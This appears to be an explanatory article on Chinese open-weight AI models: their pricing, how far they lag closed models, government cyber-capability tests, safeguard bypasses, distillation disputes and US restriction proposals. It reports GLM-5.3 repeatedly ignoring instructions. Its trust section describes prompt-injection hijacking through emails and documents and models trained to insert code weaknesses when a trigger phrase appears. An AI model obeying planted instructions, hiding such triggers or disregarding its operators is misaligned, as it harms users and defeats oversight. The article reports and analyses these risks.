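| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | $10.00 | October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $10.00 | October |

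Moonshot's newest flagship costs the same per token as one of OpenAI's closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens to complete the evaluator's tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. At $10 per million tokens, that output costs $1,500 instead of $870, so a buyer who looks only at the price per token will underestimate the bill.

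Cheaper models can still be the sensible choice for routine work. Axios lists coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as jobs that rarely need the smartest model. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that using a top model for them is like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". In Ramp's data, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, although many considered it the best model on the market. But a business that doesn't want to pay for Fable 5 can buy a cheaper American model. Interconnects, a newsletter unrelated to Xu's similarly named one, argues that open models make a task far cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

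*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long buyers wait for an open model to catch up. It takes an open-weight model's score and finds when a public closed model first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The leader on that date, Fable 5.2, scored 368. At release, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, so the Chinese labs have gained ground, although Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024.

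Other estimates put open models further behind closed ones. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. The private tests are probably the better guide, since models may have trained on the public questions. Raschka's three-month estimate may understate Kimi's lag for the same reason. His comparison also leaves out models that the closed labs haven't released.

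American companies now have more choice than Cursor had in March. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka put it 177 days behind the best closed models, about three months further back than Kimi.

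## The dispute over safety, security and competition

Yang's July 2024 article "Why Chinese companies are betting on open-source AI" presents open models as an alternative to an industry run by a few rich companies, and doesn't discuss misuse. The title of Yang's July 2026 WIRED article, "China's Open AI Models Are Challenging Silicon Valley's Playbook", is also about competition, though the title alone doesn't show how much the article says about safety. Between the two articles, Chinese open-weight models became good enough at hacking for the British and American governments to test them, and members of Congress began asking why American companies were using them.

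### Misuse

The developer of a closed model can watch for criminal use, block requests, ban customers, repair a safeguard that fails or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up those options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anyone can then run a private copy that nobody monitors. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

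The institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, also sees benefits in open weights. They offer privacy and a model that won't change, and they let researchers study a model's internal workings, which one of the institute's own teams needs to do for its safety research.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests run just before Moonshot released K3's weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards agency, NIST. One test, ExploitBench, gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that can run any code the attacker likes, while the best American models did so for an average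 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

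The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. A criminal choosing among publicly available models would therefore find K3 more competitive than its scores suggest.

Defenders can use the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open model equally good at hacking. UK AISI estimated that this gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had shrunk to four to seven months by June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and on the simulated network it matched one nearly seven months older. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts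 with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, but DeepSeek's model did not get as far, and repeated attempts are little use if they all stall at the same step.

### Z.ai's GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, intensified the dispute in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, then released them under the permissive MIT License. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

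In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this result. But outside evaluators, including CAISI in September, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model they had tested for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the private security firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

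Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models differ. Anthropic compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, its own model, which it restricted to selected organisations in April because of the model's hacking ability. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag. Six or seven months before August was the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. On either estimate, the lag is much shorter than the time many organisations take to replace old software.

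There is at least one reported case of criminal use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, describes hacks of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Citing public reports, the committees write that the attacker used a Chinese-made tool for testing network defences that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is evidence that criminals use Chinese models, but it is weaker evidence that releasing the weights made the difference, because an attacker could also rent such a model through an API.

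Defenders use open-weight models too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions that Hugging Face used them to fend off an attack, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems. These defensive uses are a reasonable argument for release, but it depends on defenders acting at least as quickly as attackers.

Open weights also help outside testers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers, and found that the safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a well-known trick for getting round refusals, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American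 models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

Those results are useful to a company deciding whether to adopt the model, but testing can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The results can also arrive late. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the findings then stayed inside the government for months. The official considers the joint test of K3, which the agencies published before the weights came out, a better example.

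### Whether users can trust the models

Some of the worry about Chinese AI is about apps and has little to do with weights. When people type into DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own app, the company receives the text and can store it, but running the weights on their own machine sends the developer nothing. If they rent the model from an American host, the host sees the text but the Chinese developer need not. CAISI warns that its results for downloaded weights may not hold for Z.ai's API, especially on safeguards and security.

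Running the model at home doesn't remove what it learned in training. Willison (2025) remarked that Alibaba's Qwen 3 "certainly has baked in opinions about the status of Taiwan". Users can fine-tune a model to change such answers, but only if they notice them. A slanted account of Taiwan is a serious fault in a history tutor but probably makes no difference to a program that sorts invoices.

Hijacking is a more practical danger for businesses. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it obeys them. Local hosting gives little protection, since the agent still reads what outsiders send. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported security weaknesses as well as censorship in DeepSeek's models. Agents built on them were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built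 on leading American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. For each scenario, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and tried it through emails, calendar events and documents, but none hijacked the model. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A buyer therefore learns more from the results for a particular model than from its country of origin.

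Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to write sound code in nearly all cases but insert a weakness when its input contains a certain phrase or company name. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they included the trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee lists behaviour that "ordinary evaluations may not detect" among the risks of Chinese models. The published tests of K3 and GLM-5.2 can't show whether either model has such behaviour, because they covered abilities, refusals and hijacking but not hidden triggers.

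Publishing the training data would help a little, because investigators could look for planted examples. But searching trillions of words would take a long time, and a developer could leave those examples out. Closed American models also have secret training data, and outsiders can't inspect their weights. American companies trust these models more mainly because they can sue the developers and because the developers don't answer to Beijing. A company can limit the damage a model could do by giving it access only to the files and tools it needs and by reviewing the code it writes.

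### Distillation

Training data is also central to the charge that Chinese labs copied American models. Distillation is a common technique, and DeepSeek openly used it to make small versions of R1. The American complaint is that Chinese labs distilled closed models without permission and hid their identities.

The White House accused Moonshot of distillation in July 2026. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) reports that the advisory accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies (computers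 that disguise where requests come from) to collect other models' outputs.

Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials replied in July talks with the Americans by defending distillation as a standard technique. It is one, and it isn't in itself illegal. But that defence doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts, or the fact that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

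The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kyle Chan takes the second view in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). He argues that K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it, and that China has put a great deal of talent and money into AI.

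The labs' published designs support Chan's view. A model's answers can teach another model how to reason through a problem or lay out a program, but they don't reveal the structure of the network that produced them. DeepSeek couldn't have got its memory-saving form of attention by questioning ChatGPT. Distillation could still have saved the labs a lot of expensive work on training examples, but nobody outside the labs can measure how much.

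The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. American labs block many hacking requests, so a lab training on their models' answers would collect few good examples of hacking. But GLM-5.3 did far better within weeks, so either Z.ai had another way of teaching these skills or the explanation is wrong.

Distillation would be difficult to stop even if everyone agreed that stopping it was important. Chan points out that a large distillation campaign is hard to tell apart from legitimate heavy use. A customer that sends millions of coding questions may be training a rival model or may just have a lot of code. Chan thinks the US government should help the American labs coordinate, because a group of accounts spread across several labs may look harmless to each one.

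### Effects on American labs

Chan sees Chinese models as a threat to the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are counting on fees to repay the enormous cost of their data centres and training. Chan roughly estimates that the Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capabilities for a fraction of the price, and says part of the market is switching to them. Chan compares this with how Chinese companies took market share from American ones in cars and consumer electronics.

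So far, though, Ramp's spending data show no sign that the American labs are losing much money to open models. For customers who need it, the last 10 percent of capability may be worth more than the first 90. Chinese labs also don't always undercut their rivals, as the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. The American labs look safest while they stay several months ahead and customers keep finding work that only the newest models can do. If progress slowed, open models would catch up, and the closed labs would have to cut prices to keep their customers.

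The House Homeland Security Committee argues that this competition is unfair because state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing allow the leading Chinese developers to afford heavy losses. Liang Wenfeng has told investors that DeepSeek's servers pay for themselves in about ten months. Both claims can be true, because a lab can profit on each answer it sells and still lose money overall due to the high cost of research and training.

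These companies have support from investors as well as the state. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was worth about $65 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange in mid-July 2026, according to CAISI. That is around 620 times its revenue. At that valuation, it can cover its losses for a long time by selling shares, much as American start-ups do.

The committees also fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and then face higher prices or restrictions. They cite new licences, such as K3's, that make some large users negotiate, and reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Open weights offer partial protection, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it under its original licence, whatever Beijing decides later. A restriction would still cut the company off from the next version, which could be serious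 because models become outdated within months.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Kimi K3 set off a debate in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm there and in Washington on the day Moonshot announced it. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that the argument was still going when the weights came out eleven days later. (Alibaba owns Feng's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.)

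A ban could stop American cloud companies from selling K3 and make law-abiding businesses remove it, which would address concerns about dependence and many of those about competition. It would do very little about hacking, because a criminal or a foreign government could keep using a downloaded copy.

Start-ups would bear much of the burden. All three models on Cursor's list of possible bases for Composer 2 were Chinese. A year earlier, in a passage that Willison quotes, Nathan Lambert, who works on the American open model OLMo, wrote that without DeepSeek and Qwen the top tier of open models consisted of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Their restrictive licences, he wrote, could lead a company's IT department to reject them. The House committees concede that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance. Amazon's Ergo, which came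 out eleven days after their report, may weaken the objection that no such alternative exists.

Congress has mostly considered milder measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released their report on 20 November (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The investigation had begun in April with letters to companies including Cursor's developer, Anysphere. The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

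The comparison is only partly convincing. Network equipment carries other people's traffic and needs updates from its maker, while a downloaded model is a file that can run without any connection to China. But a model is worse in another respect, as the chairmen point out, because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it much harder to find than a radio on a tower.

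*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises several of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, test the models systematically and start a national programme to build American open-weight ones. Under these proposals, a start-up with no government customers could apparently keep using Kimi. The chairmen also call for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have learned about Kimi without a developer intercepting the program's traffic.
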